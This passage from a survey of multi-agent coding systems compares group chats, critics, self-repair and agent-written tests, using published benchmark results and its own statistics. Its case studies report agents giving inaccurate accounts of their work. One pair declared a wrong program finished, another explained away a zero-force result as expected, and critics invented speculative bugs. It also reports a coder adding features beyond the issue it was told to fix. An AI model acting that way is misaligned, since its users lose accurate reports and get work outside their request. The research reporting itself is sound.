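Yu and colleagues highlight gains of 20.17% and 8.67% from restricting the context. These are percentage points; the relative gains are 44% and 39%. In those two cases, the team with shared context did no better, or barely better, than one direct prompt. The other two gains are much smaller, at 1.68 points on CWEval (two tasks) and 2.30 points on BaxBench (nine tasks). Model strength alone doesn't explain the size of the effect, since sharing context hurt GPT-4o-mini more on one benchmark and GPT-4o more on the other.

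One explanation is that agents start doing one another's jobs. Yu and colleagues give an example from a shared dialogue between two critics, one for security and one for functionality. The program looked up the full path of a destination that didn't exist yet, so it got no path. The functionality critic should have caught this, but after reading the security critic's comments, it wrote about security too.

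Unlike the shared version, an ordinary group chat doesn't necessarily broadcast the reasoning behind agents' messages, and it has a manager instead of MACGEN's fixed order. The shared version also merged the reviewer's two checks into one session, so the context passed between agents wasn't the only change.

A shared dialogue can also work well. On BaxBench, Yu and colleagues compared MACGEN with INDICT, an older system in which a safety critic and a helpfulness critic talk to each other. With Claude Sonnet 5, a single direct prompt scored 42.35%, INDICT 59.69% and MACGEN 61.22%. With GPT-5.1, the scores were 35.71%, 48.47% and 51.53%, in the same order. The systems differ in other ways, but INDICT's shared dialogue didn't prevent a large improvement over the direct prompt.

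MACGEN's advisor seems to help partly by bringing in outside knowledge. With GPT-4o on CWEval, adding only the advisor to the coder raised the combined score from 50.42% to 66.39%, compared with 62.18% for only the reviewer and 54.62% for only the planner. The advisor looks up passages from published security standards, and without that step the full team's score fell from 70.59% to 62.18%. However, adding only the advisor also lowered the share of programs that worked from 80.67% to 73.95%. Adding the planner as well raised it to 78.99%. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, the full team scored the same as one direct prompt to GPT-4o.

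Restricting what agents see can also hide mistakes. In the share-price conversation, the user told the group that the sale had to come after the purchase, and every agent could see this in the shared transcript. If a planner had left the rule out of the plan and the critic had received only the plan and the program, the critic could have approved a program that broke it. Some faults also appear only when two agents' outputs are considered together. Lyu and colleagues found that a wrong choice of programming language usually caused a failure only in combination with an error in another item, so checking each item separately could miss the problem.

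A developer can let agents share more than the latest artifact without sharing everything. Fu and colleagues describe coding teams that use the code repository, tests and execution records as a common workspace. Every agent can then look up the current program and its test results without reading the whole discussion behind them. The user's messages belong there too, because a plan or program may leave out part of what the user asked for.

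## How agents correct one another's code

In the share-price conversation, the critic caught a fault by reading the code and asking about the dates. A good test could also have exposed it, but running the program would not have. A group chat can correct code using a critic's opinion, another agent's tests, and the result of running the program. These kinds of feedback differ in what they can detect and how often they're wrong.

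### The correction loop

A typical round of correction has five steps:

1. The coder posts a program.
2. A critic reads the program, a tester writes tests for it, or the executor runs it.
3. That agent posts an objection, a set of tests, or the program's output and errors.
4. The coder decides whether the feedback points to a real fault and, if so, changes the program.
5. The manager sends the new version for another check, because a repair can introduce a fault of its own.

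A critic's opinion can cover anything in the conversation, including what the user meant, but the critic may miss a real fault or object to correct code. A test is narrower. It checks whether the program returns the expected output for a given input, which the executor can establish by running it. If the tester got the expected output wrong, a correct program will fail. The result of running the code is the most reliable of the three, but it only shows what the program did. In the share-price example, the program did output $4,000, but the program was wrong.

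A system can use several of these signals in turn. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (Park and Chung, 2026) describes six agents that design mechanical structures by calculating where material should go. A coder, an executor and a reviewer revise the program until it runs. A critic then compares the finished design, including images of it, with the user's request. If the design falls short, the critic sends instructions to the agent responsible, which may be the one that formulated the problem rather than the coder.

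### What running the code adds

A model that reads a program has to predict what the program will do, and *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) notes that models do this unreliably. Running the code shows what it does, and can also reveal facts that nobody has mentioned in the conversation, such as a spreadsheet's column names or the version of an installed library.

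A critic that runs on the coder's model and only reads the program has no new information. It can still notice something the coder overlooked, since it is told to look for faults. But if the coder misread an ambiguous request, the critic may well misread it the same way. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time couldn't improve their reasoning without external feedback, and gave code execution as one useful source of that feedback.

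A small recent test had a similar result. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) had a single agent compare nine invoices with an expense report. They asked it to verify its work in five trials where it had found the right discrepancy, and it switched to a wrong answer in three of them.

Critics that don't run code can also raise many false alarms. *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025) describes a team of verifying agents that caught 76% of bugs without running anything, but flagged half of the correct programs. Six of its 14 false alarms were for missing exception handling, which the team's designers had chosen to require even though the programs were correct without it. A system that ran tests had a false-alarm rate of 8.6%.

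Error messages can help with repairing errors as well as detecting them. In *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B translated programs from C to Rust. Each of 81 translations that the compiler had rejected was restarted from the same point in two ways. When the model was given the compiler's message, it got past the next check in 36 cases (44.4%), 17.3 percentage points more than when it was only steered away from its failed attempt. Passing the check meant that the compiler accepted the code up to that point, not that the whole program worked.

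### Self-repair

Researchers call the pair's loop of running and fixing code self-repair. A critic is only worth adding if it improves on this.

Self-repair works fairly well when the feedback is good. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to four chances to repair each failed program. Pass rates rose by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The first two repairs produced at least three-quarters of the gain. The models fixed about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran but returned a wrong answer. Self-repair is therefore weakest on the faults a critic is supposed to catch. The error messages came from the same tests that decided the final score, and users can rarely supply such complete tests.

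Repairing a failed program is not always better than writing a new one. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared the two approaches using the same total number of programs, counting each repair as a program. On a set of programming challenges, GPT-4 had a slightly higher pass rate (1.05 times) when it wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once than when it wrote 20 new ones. Its pass rate was slightly lower (0.97 times) when it wrote two programs and repaired each up to ten times than when it wrote 22 new ones.

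The same study provides one of the better arguments for a critic. When human programmers rather than GPT-4 explained the faults, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Replacing GPT-3.5's explanations with GPT-4's also improved the results at every budget. Good explanations clearly help, but these came from people or a stronger model, and a critic that runs on the coder's own model lacks that advantage.

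Showing a small model its failed program can lower its pass rate compared with a fresh attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Fresh attempts had the highest pass rate at the two smaller sizes and were statistically level with the best method at the largest. The study found no significant difference between real execution feedback and a placebo at any size. Compared with a fresh attempt, showing a model its failed program with the placebo lowered the pass rate by 6.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.9 points at 3 billion. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) also separates the effect of rereading failed code from that of seeing evidence against it, and argues that fresh attempts on the same budget are the proper comparison.

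A group chat keeps every failed program in the shared transcript, so a small coding model may do better with a clean start than with another round of discussion. Arimbur found that repair compares better with fresh attempts as models become more capable, so this is less of a concern with stronger models. Fresh attempts also require a way to pick the right program, which is usually a good set of tests.

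### Tests written by another agent

If the user supplies no tests, an agent can write them. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write ten tests for each problem and then repair their programs using the results. On HumanEval, GPT-4o got about 90% of the expected outputs right, but it got all of them right for only 59% of the problems. One wrong expected output is enough to make a correct program fail.

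Because of those wrong tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on HumanEval fell from 94.5% to 87.2% after two rounds of repair with detailed reports from its own tests. With the benchmark's tests, it rose to 97.6%. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% when told only whether its program had failed the tests it wrote, but the other three models did not improve. When a model gets most programs wrong, a failed test is more likely to indicate a real bug.

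In these experiments, the same model wrote the program and the tests. A separate tester's mistakes could be more independent of the programmer's, particularly if the tester never sees the program, as in AgentCoder. But the tester in *AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) receives the finished program along with the task, so its tests may repeat the program's assumptions.

Kumar and colleagues ran the team on 100 GitHub issues with GPT-4o, removing one agent at a time. The full team resolved 42 issues. It resolved 38 without the critic, 31 without the debugger, which repairs failed programs, and 28 without the tester. The 14-issue loss without the tester reflects more than the value of the tests, because in the procedure they describe, removing the tester also removes the test runs and the repairs that follow. Removing the critic mattered much less. The critic only passes or fails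 the work, so it can't repair anything directly, and a difference of four issues could be chance.

Some of the tester's tests also misdirected the repairs because they fitted the observed failure too closely or depended on details, such as a function name, that the repair had changed.

Writing more tests doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) models tests that tend to detect the same faults, and finds that the detection rate levels off as more tests are added. Ten tests that all use steadily rising prices, for example, would miss the date error in the share-price program just as one would.

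Strong coding agents may gain little from extra tests because they already run code as they work. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied single agents on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote new test files, so they told it to write at least one per issue. It solved 359 of the 500 issues both with and without the instruction. With the instruction, it solved 27 issues it had previously failed, failed 27 it had previously solved, and produced about 20% more output tokens.

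Kimi K2 Thinking normally wrote tests for almost every issue. When told not to, it solved 304 issues instead of 317, not a significant difference, and used 49% fewer input tokens. The agents' test files contained more print statements than assertions, so the agents seem to have used the tests largely to see what the program was doing. A separate tester might write better checks, but a coder with a command line can already observe the program without one.

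### When review helps

Whether a critic improves the final code depends on five quantities:

- *e* is the coder's error rate, the share of its programs that are wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the critic detects an error.
- *r* is the chance that the coder then repairs it.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct programs to which the critic objects.
- *b* is the chance that a false alarm leads the coder to break a correct program.

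Review turns a share *e·d·r* of all programs from wrong to right. It turns a share (1 − *e*)·*f·b* from right to wrong. The change in the pass rate is the difference between the two, so review helps when

*e·d·r* > (1 − *e*)·*f·b*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *d* is 0.5, *r* is 0.6, and *f* and *b* are both 0.2. If the coder gets 30% of programs wrong, review repairs 9% of all programs and breaks 2.8%, which raises the pass rate by 6.2 percentage points. If the coder gets only 5% wrong, review repairs 1.5% and breaks 3.8%, which lowers the pass rate by 2.3 points. The break-even error rate is *f·b* / (*d·r* + *f·b*), or about 12%.

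The same critic can therefore improve results on hard tasks and worsen them on easy ones. But a task that is hard for the coder is often hard for the critic too. If *d* fell to 0.2 and *r* to 0.3, the break-even error rate would be 40%, and review would no longer help a coder that gets 30% of its programs wrong. Better coding models also leave fewer errors to find, so critics must raise fewer false alarms to remain useful.

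*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) derives an equivalent rule, that retrying flagged answers helps on average only if the share that are actually wrong exceeds *b* / (*r* + *b*). With the invented numbers, this threshold is 25%. The critic's objections are right 52% of the time when the coder's error rate is 30%, but only 12% when it's 5%.

Finding a fault is of little use if the coder can't fix it. Hegde tested LLaMA-2-7B, an old and weak model, on school mathematics. About 88% of the answers that an error detector flagged were wrong, but no retry policy improved accuracy significantly, because the model repaired only about 12% of its wrong answers.

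Current models can do far better than the invented critic, at least on short programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six recent models review short Python and Java programs, explain any fault and propose a fix. They missed only 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. When they rightly rejected a program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. At these rates, review would fix more programs than it broke if more than about 6% of the coder's programs were wrong, even if every false alarm broke a correct program. However, the bugs were planted in short functions, and a critic may find such a bug more easily than a misunderstanding it shares with the coder.

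False-alarm rates vary widely between studies. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models wrongly rejected an average of 60.7% of correct programs. When Farrag repeated the experiment with the same prompt and newer models, they rejected 20.3% by the original scoring. The rate fell to 5.9% after a check of the benchmark's labels, which had marked some defective programs as correct. In a study of hardware code that Farrag cites, different models rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct modules. A developer can't assume a low rate without measuring it for the model and kind of code in question.

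Records from everyday use often don't include the rate of false alarms. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues examined 522 sessions of their company's financial-analysis product. Critics sent work back in 392 of them, and the researchers credit the code critic with resolving 337. They count all 392 as sessions with errors but acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms, so critics may have rejected correct work in some of those sessions.

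### Adversarial Review

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested whether a second reviewing agent could make the first more accurate. A coder writes a program and a reviewer looks for faults. A third agent, the critic, then judges the review and may add faults that the reviewer missed. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds, and the coder revises the program only after they agree. The process ends when the reviewer finds no faults in a version and the critic immediately agrees.

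Qiu and Gill compared this protocol with five alternatives on 105 LiveCodeBench tasks, 57 of them tagged as hard. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | Agents | Passed, all 105 tasks | Passed, 57 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot: one attempt, no review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-refinement: the coder criticises its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
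| MARS: three independent reviewers and a meta-reviewer | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 85% and 43 hard tasks for MARS, which doesn't match the table.

Simply adding one or two reviewers made no real difference. Adversarial Review passed 91 tasks, ten more than zero-shot and five more than MARS. Eight of the ten extra passes over zero-shot were on hard tasks, which fits the expectation that review helps most where the coder makes more errors.

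The sample is too small to establish that Adversarial Review is better than MARS. Even if Adversarial Review passed every task that MARS passed and five more, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Its lead over zero-shot is more convincing, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many tasks only zero-shot passed, which the totals don't show.

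The methods also used different amounts of computation. With one or two reviewers, the coder revised its program once, and MARS allowed at most two rounds of review. Adversarial Review continued until a version passed without objections, so some of its gain could come from additional revisions rather than the critic. It would have been fairer to compare it with one reviewer and as many revisions, or with several fresh attempts using the same number of tokens. None of the agents ran code in this experiment either, so the zero-shot baseline is weaker than a pair.

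### The critic that gives way

Qiu and Gill next tested the reviews themselves on SWE-PRBench, which has 100 pull requests (proposed code changes) from real software projects. A language model compared each method's comments with those of the human reviewers and calculated an F1 score. Adversarial Review scored lowest, at 0.457. A single reviewer scored 0.495, MARS 0.501 and two independent reviewers 0.503.

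In one of two cases that illustrate the problem, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug. The judge classed three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. The critic had raised the false-alarm rate in the inequality.

In the other case, the reviewer approved a change that contained a real bug. The critic pointed out the bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave way. The final review didn't mention the bug. MARS, whose reviewers don't talk to one another, caught it. Here the discussion lowered the detection rate by producing a false consensus.

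Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that the critic had to agree with the reviewer, cite code that contradicted it, or raise a concern without such evidence. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed the bug or ruled it out. With the same agents and model, F1 rose to 0.533, the best result of the five. They based the new prompts on failures from the same benchmark, so the score may overstate how well the prompts would work on other pull requests. Still, a developer could easily require evidence from the critic in any group chat.

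### Results on real repositories

The experiment most relevant to a comparison with pairs used all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The zero-shot baseline, the coding agent Claude Code, amounts to a well-equipped pair and resolved 71.6% of the issues. MARS resolved 72.6% and Adversarial Review 75.2%, using the original prompts without the evidence rule. Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the baseline, partly because its agents reviewed a written plan before reviewing the code.

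The improvement over the baseline is 18 issues. It would be statistically significant only if no more than about 75 issues had different outcomes under the two methods. When Chen, Peng and colleagues changed their agents' instructions about writing tests, between 39 and 105 of the same 500 issues changed outcome, depending on the model. The gain may therefore be real or just ordinary variation between runs. Some models' training data may also have included these issues. According to *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), OpenAI has warned of growing contamination in SWE-bench Verified and recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

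Two of the issues show how the same kind of discussion can improve a patch or ruin it. In the plotting library Matplotlib, clearing a chart made hidden axis labels reappear. The baseline and MARS tried to restore the settings after the program had erased them, and both patches failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake at first, but the critic noticed it. The coder then changed the function that erased the settings, and this shorter patch passed.

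The other issue, in the astronomy library Astropy, was a request for one new option when writing tables. The baseline added it in 24 lines and passed. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic didn't reject the question as irrelevant. The coder responded by adding a new reading function and removing an existing setting, and the patch failed. Qiu and Gill suggest making the limits of the task more explicit in future versions, although the coder in this experiment had already been instructed to fix exactly the issue described and add no features.

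## The first direct test: four agents against two

Qiu and Gill's reviewers followed a fixed protocol, with no manager to decide who spoke. The first experiment to compare a manager-led group chat with a pair was a pilot study in the 2023 AutoGen paper by Wu and colleagues. They wanted to find out whether the group chat was necessary and whether the role-play prompt was a good way to choose speakers.

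### The pilot study

Wu and colleagues wrote 12 complex tasks by hand, including the share-price task, and gave them to three systems:

- **Pair:** an assistant that wrote code and a user proxy that ran it.
- **Group chat:** the user proxy, engineer, critic and executor from the share-price example, with a manager that used the role-play prompt.
- **Task-based group chat:** the same four agents, with a manager that used the task-based prompt.

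They tested each system with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The first table shows how many of the 12 tasks each system solved.

| Model | Pair | Group chat | Task-based group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 11 | 8 |

The second shows the average number of language-model calls per task and the number of termination failures, which are runs that didn't stop when they should have.

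| Model and measure | Pair | Group chat | Task-based group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, model calls | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, termination failures | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, model calls | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| GPT-4, termination failures | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The group with the role-play prompt solved the most tasks with both models. Wu and colleagues also write that this prompt led to fewer model calls than the task-based one, but in their own figures it led to more. The role-play group did make fewer calls than the pair.

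### What 12 tasks can show

All three systems attempted the same tasks, so the right comparison is task by task. A sign test does this by counting only the tasks on which two systems had different outcomes. If the systems were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. When *n* such tasks all favour the same system, the two-sided p-value is

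p = 2 × (1/2)^*n*

Wu and colleagues report how many tasks each system solved, but not which ones. With GPT-4, the strongest case for the group is that it solved every task the pair solved and two more. This gives a p-value of 0.5, meaning that two equally good systems would show a gap at least that large half the time. If the group failed one task that the pair solved, it must have solved three that the pair failed, and the p-value is 0.63. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap is one task and the p-value is 1.

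The pilot could not have shown a statistically significant improvement in success. For the p-value to fall below 0.05, the group would have to solve at least six tasks that the pair failed, and fail none that the pair solved. But the pair failed only three tasks with GPT-4 and four with GPT-3.5-turbo, so if the group had solved all 12, the p-values would have been 0.25 and 0.125 respectively. If the group kept gaining one task in six and losing none, it would need about 36 tasks to gain six.

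The group may still have been better, and going from nine successes to 11 would be a worthwhile improvement if it held up on more tasks. The comparison between the two prompts is also inconclusive, since the largest gap is three tasks and the p-value is at least 0.25. With each model, the task-based group solved one task fewer than the pair. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that adding a critic and a separate executor is enough to beat a pair.

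### Stopping properly

The evidence on termination is stronger than the evidence on tasks solved. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the pair failed to stop on nine tasks and the group on none (p ≈ 0.004). With GPT-4, the two differed on only three tasks (p = 0.25). The pilot's clearest finding is therefore that the group stopped more reliably than the pair when both used GPT-3.5-turbo.

A run that doesn't stop may still have produced the right answer. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the pair had eight successes and nine termination failures on 12 tasks, so on at least five tasks it solved the problem but kept talking.

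A likely cause is the stopping rule, which relies on the assistant to write "TERMINATE" when it has finished. Wu and colleagues observe that GPT-4 generally follows the assistant's instructions better than GPT-3.5-turbo, which fits the drop from nine failures to three.

A developer could change this rule without adding any agents. The same paper describes another pair that looks up documents before writing code and ends the chat when the assistant's message contains neither code nor a request for more documents. A rule like this might have prevented many of the pilot pair's termination failures.

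The groups stopped properly with either selection prompt, so the role-play prompt can't be the reason they did. Stopping properly also didn't lead to more successes, since the task-based group always stopped properly and still solved the fewest tasks.

### The manager's own calls

According to the reported figures, with GPT-3.5-turbo the group made 46% fewer model calls than the pair, and with GPT-4 it made 34% fewer. Some of this difference probably comes from termination again, because the pair makes more calls the longer it keeps talking.

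Wu and colleagues also don't say whether the group's figures include the manager's calls to select speakers. With those included, each reply from the engineer or critic takes two calls, and each executor turn takes one.

If the figures leave out the manager's calls, the group made more calls than they show. With GPT-4, the manager would have made at least one call for each of the agents' 4.5, for a total of at least 9, compared with 6.8 for the pair. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the total would be at least 10.6, compared with 9.9.

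If the figures include the manager's calls, the critic could have led the engineer to correct the program on at most four of the 12 tasks in the GPT-4 group, assuming that the executor ran at least once on each. The shortest useful run, with one message from the engineer and one turn for the executor, takes three calls. A run in which the critic objects and the engineer corrects the program takes at least seven, and the group averaged 4.5.

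So either the group made more model calls than the pair, or the critic led to corrections on only a minority of the tasks. Two corrections would be enough to explain the group's two additional successes with GPT-4, but only the individual conversations would show whether this happened.

### What the design can't separate

The pair and the group differed in several ways at once:

- The group had a critic.
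- The group had a separate executor, while the pair's user proxy both represented the user and ran the code.
- The engineer had a narrower role than the pair's general assistant.
- The group's conversations may have ended under a different stopping rule.
- The group had a manager, which used a particular prompt to choose speakers.

The selection prompt was the only factor that Wu and colleagues varied on its own. With GPT-4, changing that prompt made a difference of three tasks, while the pair and the better group differed by two. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the wording of one prompt could matter as much as the choice between two agents and four.

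A more informative experiment would add one part at a time. It could start with the pair, give it a better stopping rule, add a critic that speaks in a fixed order, and only then add a manager.

Wu and colleagues also don't report how they judged success, how many times they ran each task, or whether a person answered when the user proxy asked for input. They wrote the tasks themselves to test a feature of their own software. This is reasonable for a pilot, but the tasks may suit a group chat better than typical programming jobs would.

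### Later comparisons with a pair

Nobody appears to have repeated the pilot on its original 12 tasks. Three later studies compared larger AutoGen teams with a coder-executor pair, but none isolates the effect of a manager-led group chat.

The study closest in design is *MechAgents* (Ni and Buehler, 2023). It used GPT-4 for both a pair of agents and a manager-led group, and had them write programs that calculate how a solid plate deforms. The group had a planner, a scientist, an engineer, an executor, a critic and an agent that passed on the user's task.

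The pair solved the first few tasks, using error messages to correct its code. When asked for the shear stress in the plate, however, it calculated the von Mises stress instead. The program ran without errors, so the assistant treated the task as finished until a person pointed out the mistake. The group calculated the right stress on its first attempt.

Ni and Buehler next asked for the total force on one edge of a copper plate with a hole in it, after stretching the plate by two centimetres. The pair's program left out the hole and the properties of copper, and used the wrong equations. It reported a force of zero, and the assistant explained why zero was the expected result.

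The group's engineer also left out the hole at first and later got a force of zero. The critic noticed both problems. It suggested that the program might not be identifying the right-hand edge correctly, and the engineer found that this was the fault. The corrected program gave a force of about two billion newtons.

Unlike the pilot's totals, these conversations show a critic catching errors that the executor had no way to report. But Ni and Buehler describe individual conversations rather than success rates, so the pair might have solved the copper task on another attempt. They also didn't control for the number of model calls or test the group without its planner and scientist.

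In *Collaboration Dynamics and Reliability Challenges of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Tian and Zhang (2024) adapted four of the plate tasks and ran seven teams 40 times on each, using GPT-3.5-turbo. Every conversation lasted 12 turns. The agents spoke in a fixed order, chosen at random before each run, so no manager selected the speakers.

On the second task, in which one edge of the plate moves sideways, the four teams with an executor had these results:

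| Team | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Coder and executor | 0 |
| Coder, executor and critic | 6 |
| Coder, executor and two critics | 4 |
| Coder, executor, critic and rebuttal agent | 10 |

The rebuttal agent's job was to take a different view from the critic. All of the pair's programs ran, but none did what the task required, and in 38 of the 40 runs the coder never changed its first program.

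The pair did significantly worse than the team with one critic (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test) and the team with a rebuttal agent (p = 0.001). However, the test assumes independent runs, and these 40 were far from independent. Tian and Zhang set the model's randomness to zero and used the same seed throughout. The coder always spoke first, so a pair had only one possible speaking order, and its 40 runs may have been close to repeats of a single failure. The differences between the three larger teams are too small to rank them.

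Adding a critic also didn't make up for a weak model. On the two hardest tasks, only the team of coder, executor and critic produced any plots that looked right, two out of 40 on each task. All four plots were based on a wrong formula for stress. Ni and Buehler's pair of GPT-4 agents had solved versions of the second and third tasks without a critic.

*Adaptive In-conversation Team Building for Language Model Agents* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared its system, Captain Agent, with AutoGen's assistant and executor on many more tasks, using the same version of GPT-4 for both. Captain Agent divides a job into subtasks and assembles a team for each one. Each team works in a group chat in which a language model chooses the next speaker.

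Captain Agent solved 159 of HumanEval's 164 problems, compared with 154 for the pair. On DABench, a set of data-analysis questions, it solved 227 of 257, compared with 213 for the pair. The HumanEval difference is not quite significant (p = 0.06) even if Captain Agent solved every problem that the pair solved. The DABench difference is significant if the two systems had different outcomes on no more than about 40 questions.

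Besides the group chat, Captain Agent had other advantages over the pair. It could use libraries of ready-made agents and tools, and another language model reviewed each team's conversation. Song and colleagues built the agent library by running the system on about 20 questions from each dataset, and they wrote data-analysis tools to suit DABench's types of question. On GAIA, a set of general research questions, removing both libraries cut the score from 40.6% to 18.2%. They didn't repeat that test on the programming or data-analysis tasks, so it is unclear how much of the lead over the pair would remain without the libraries.

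Song and colleagues included the reviewing model partly because agents in a group chat can argue until they reach the round limit without settling their dispute. So the lack of termination failures in the 2023 pilot doesn't mean that group chats reliably stop on their own.

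## Later comparisons of teams with one agent at equal compute

A team can beat a pair simply by making more attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, and that reliable tests can pick out a correct program. Three independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the tasks without any discussion. A group that used the same computation as those three attempts and solved 80% would do far better than a single attempt, but worse than the three independent ones.

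A matched-compute comparison gives every system the same budget of tokens, model calls or money. The 2023 pilot didn't do this. Later studies have tried to, usually comparing a team with one agent instead of a pair. For coding, using one agent instead of a pair makes little difference, because one agent that can run code does the work of the pair.

### The 260 configurations

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they revised in 2026. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

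- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and the software joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gives work to three agents, checks what they return and combines it, over as many as five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate directly with one another for three rounds.
- In a hybrid team, an orchestrator directs the agents, but they can also exchange some messages directly.

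Kim and colleagues ran these five architectures with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They tested 260 configurations, each a combination of model, architecture and benchmark. Four benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, office work and planning in the game Minecraft, with 50 to 100 tasks each. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, were limited to 20 tasks each because they are expensive to run.

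The table shows average success rates on the two coding benchmarks, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Architecture | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.522 (94) | 0.344 (62) |
| Hybrid | 0.511 (92) | 0.294 (53) |
| Centralised | 0.506 (91) | 0.278 (50) |
| Decentralised | 0.494 (89) | 0.322 (58) |
| Independent | 0.444 (80) | 0.350 (63) |

Each average covers 180 runs. The paper describes the experiment as using eight models for these benchmarks, but the averages match its detailed results, which cover nine.

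No team beat the single agent on SWE-bench Verified, although the hybrid team was only two runs behind. On Terminal-Bench, the independent team was one run ahead, while the centralised team was 12 behind. With 20 tasks, the margin of error for one model and architecture is about 20 percentage points either way, so the teams can't be reliably ranked from these results. But the results make a large average benefit from coordination look unlikely, at least on tasks like these.

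The differences were much larger on the other benchmarks. On financial analysis, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On Minecraft planning, every team did worse than the single agent, which succeeded 56.8% of the time. The hybrid team succeeded 34.6% of the time and the independent team 17.0%, relative losses of 39% and 70%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well the work divides. For a financial question, one agent can study a company's filings while another reads the news and a third looks at its operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could craft an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent was necessary, because looking up the recipe was instantaneous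 and every agent could already see the inventory.

Fixing a bug also involves steps that depend on one another, since an agent has to find the fault before repairing it and repair it before testing the result. This may be why the coding teams gained so little, though their losses were much smaller than those in Minecraft.

### How closely these teams resemble a group chat

A manager-led group chat is most like the centralised team, since one component directs the work and receives the agents' messages. But Kim and colleagues' orchestrator does more than choose speakers. It divides the task into parts, which the agents can work on in parallel instead of taking turns, and then checks and combines the results.

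A group chat is closer to the decentralised team in that its agents share a transcript. None of the four designs has a dedicated critic or executor, so the experiment is better evidence on whether coordination is worthwhile than on whether a coder benefits from review.

### Overhead and the question of equal budgets

Kim and colleagues measured overhead in turns, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. They also used the tokens in records of the runs to estimate the extra work caused by failures between agents, which they called trace-level error amplification.

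| Architecture | Average turns | Overhead | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues also divided each team's failure rate by the single agent's, and this ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3, so the 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as many tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the independent team failed 55.6% of tasks and the single agent 47.8%, a ratio of 1.16. In a regression that included the other measures of coordination, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on success (p = 0.658).

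These figures may not describe coding runs well. Kim and colleagues used one value per architecture for all six benchmarks. The table containing these figures also gives a single-agent success rate of 0.466, which is the average for the four non-coding benchmarks. The average for all six would be about 0.455.

It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues report matching total reasoning tokens at an average of 4,800 per run. The centralised team would then have had about 173 tokens per turn and the single agent about 667, which could explain why coordination left the team with too little room to reason. But they also report that the single agent had about three times as much success per token, even though the two architectures had almost the same success rate. Both results can hold only if the centralised team used about three times as many tokens.

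The limits on iterations don't look equal either. The single agent could take up to ten, while the three agents in a centralised team could take up to 45 between them. If the teams did have more computation, their failure to beat the single agent on the coding tasks is stronger evidence against them. But ten iterations is a tight limit for fixing a bug in a real project, and the single agent might have done better with more.

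### The 45% threshold

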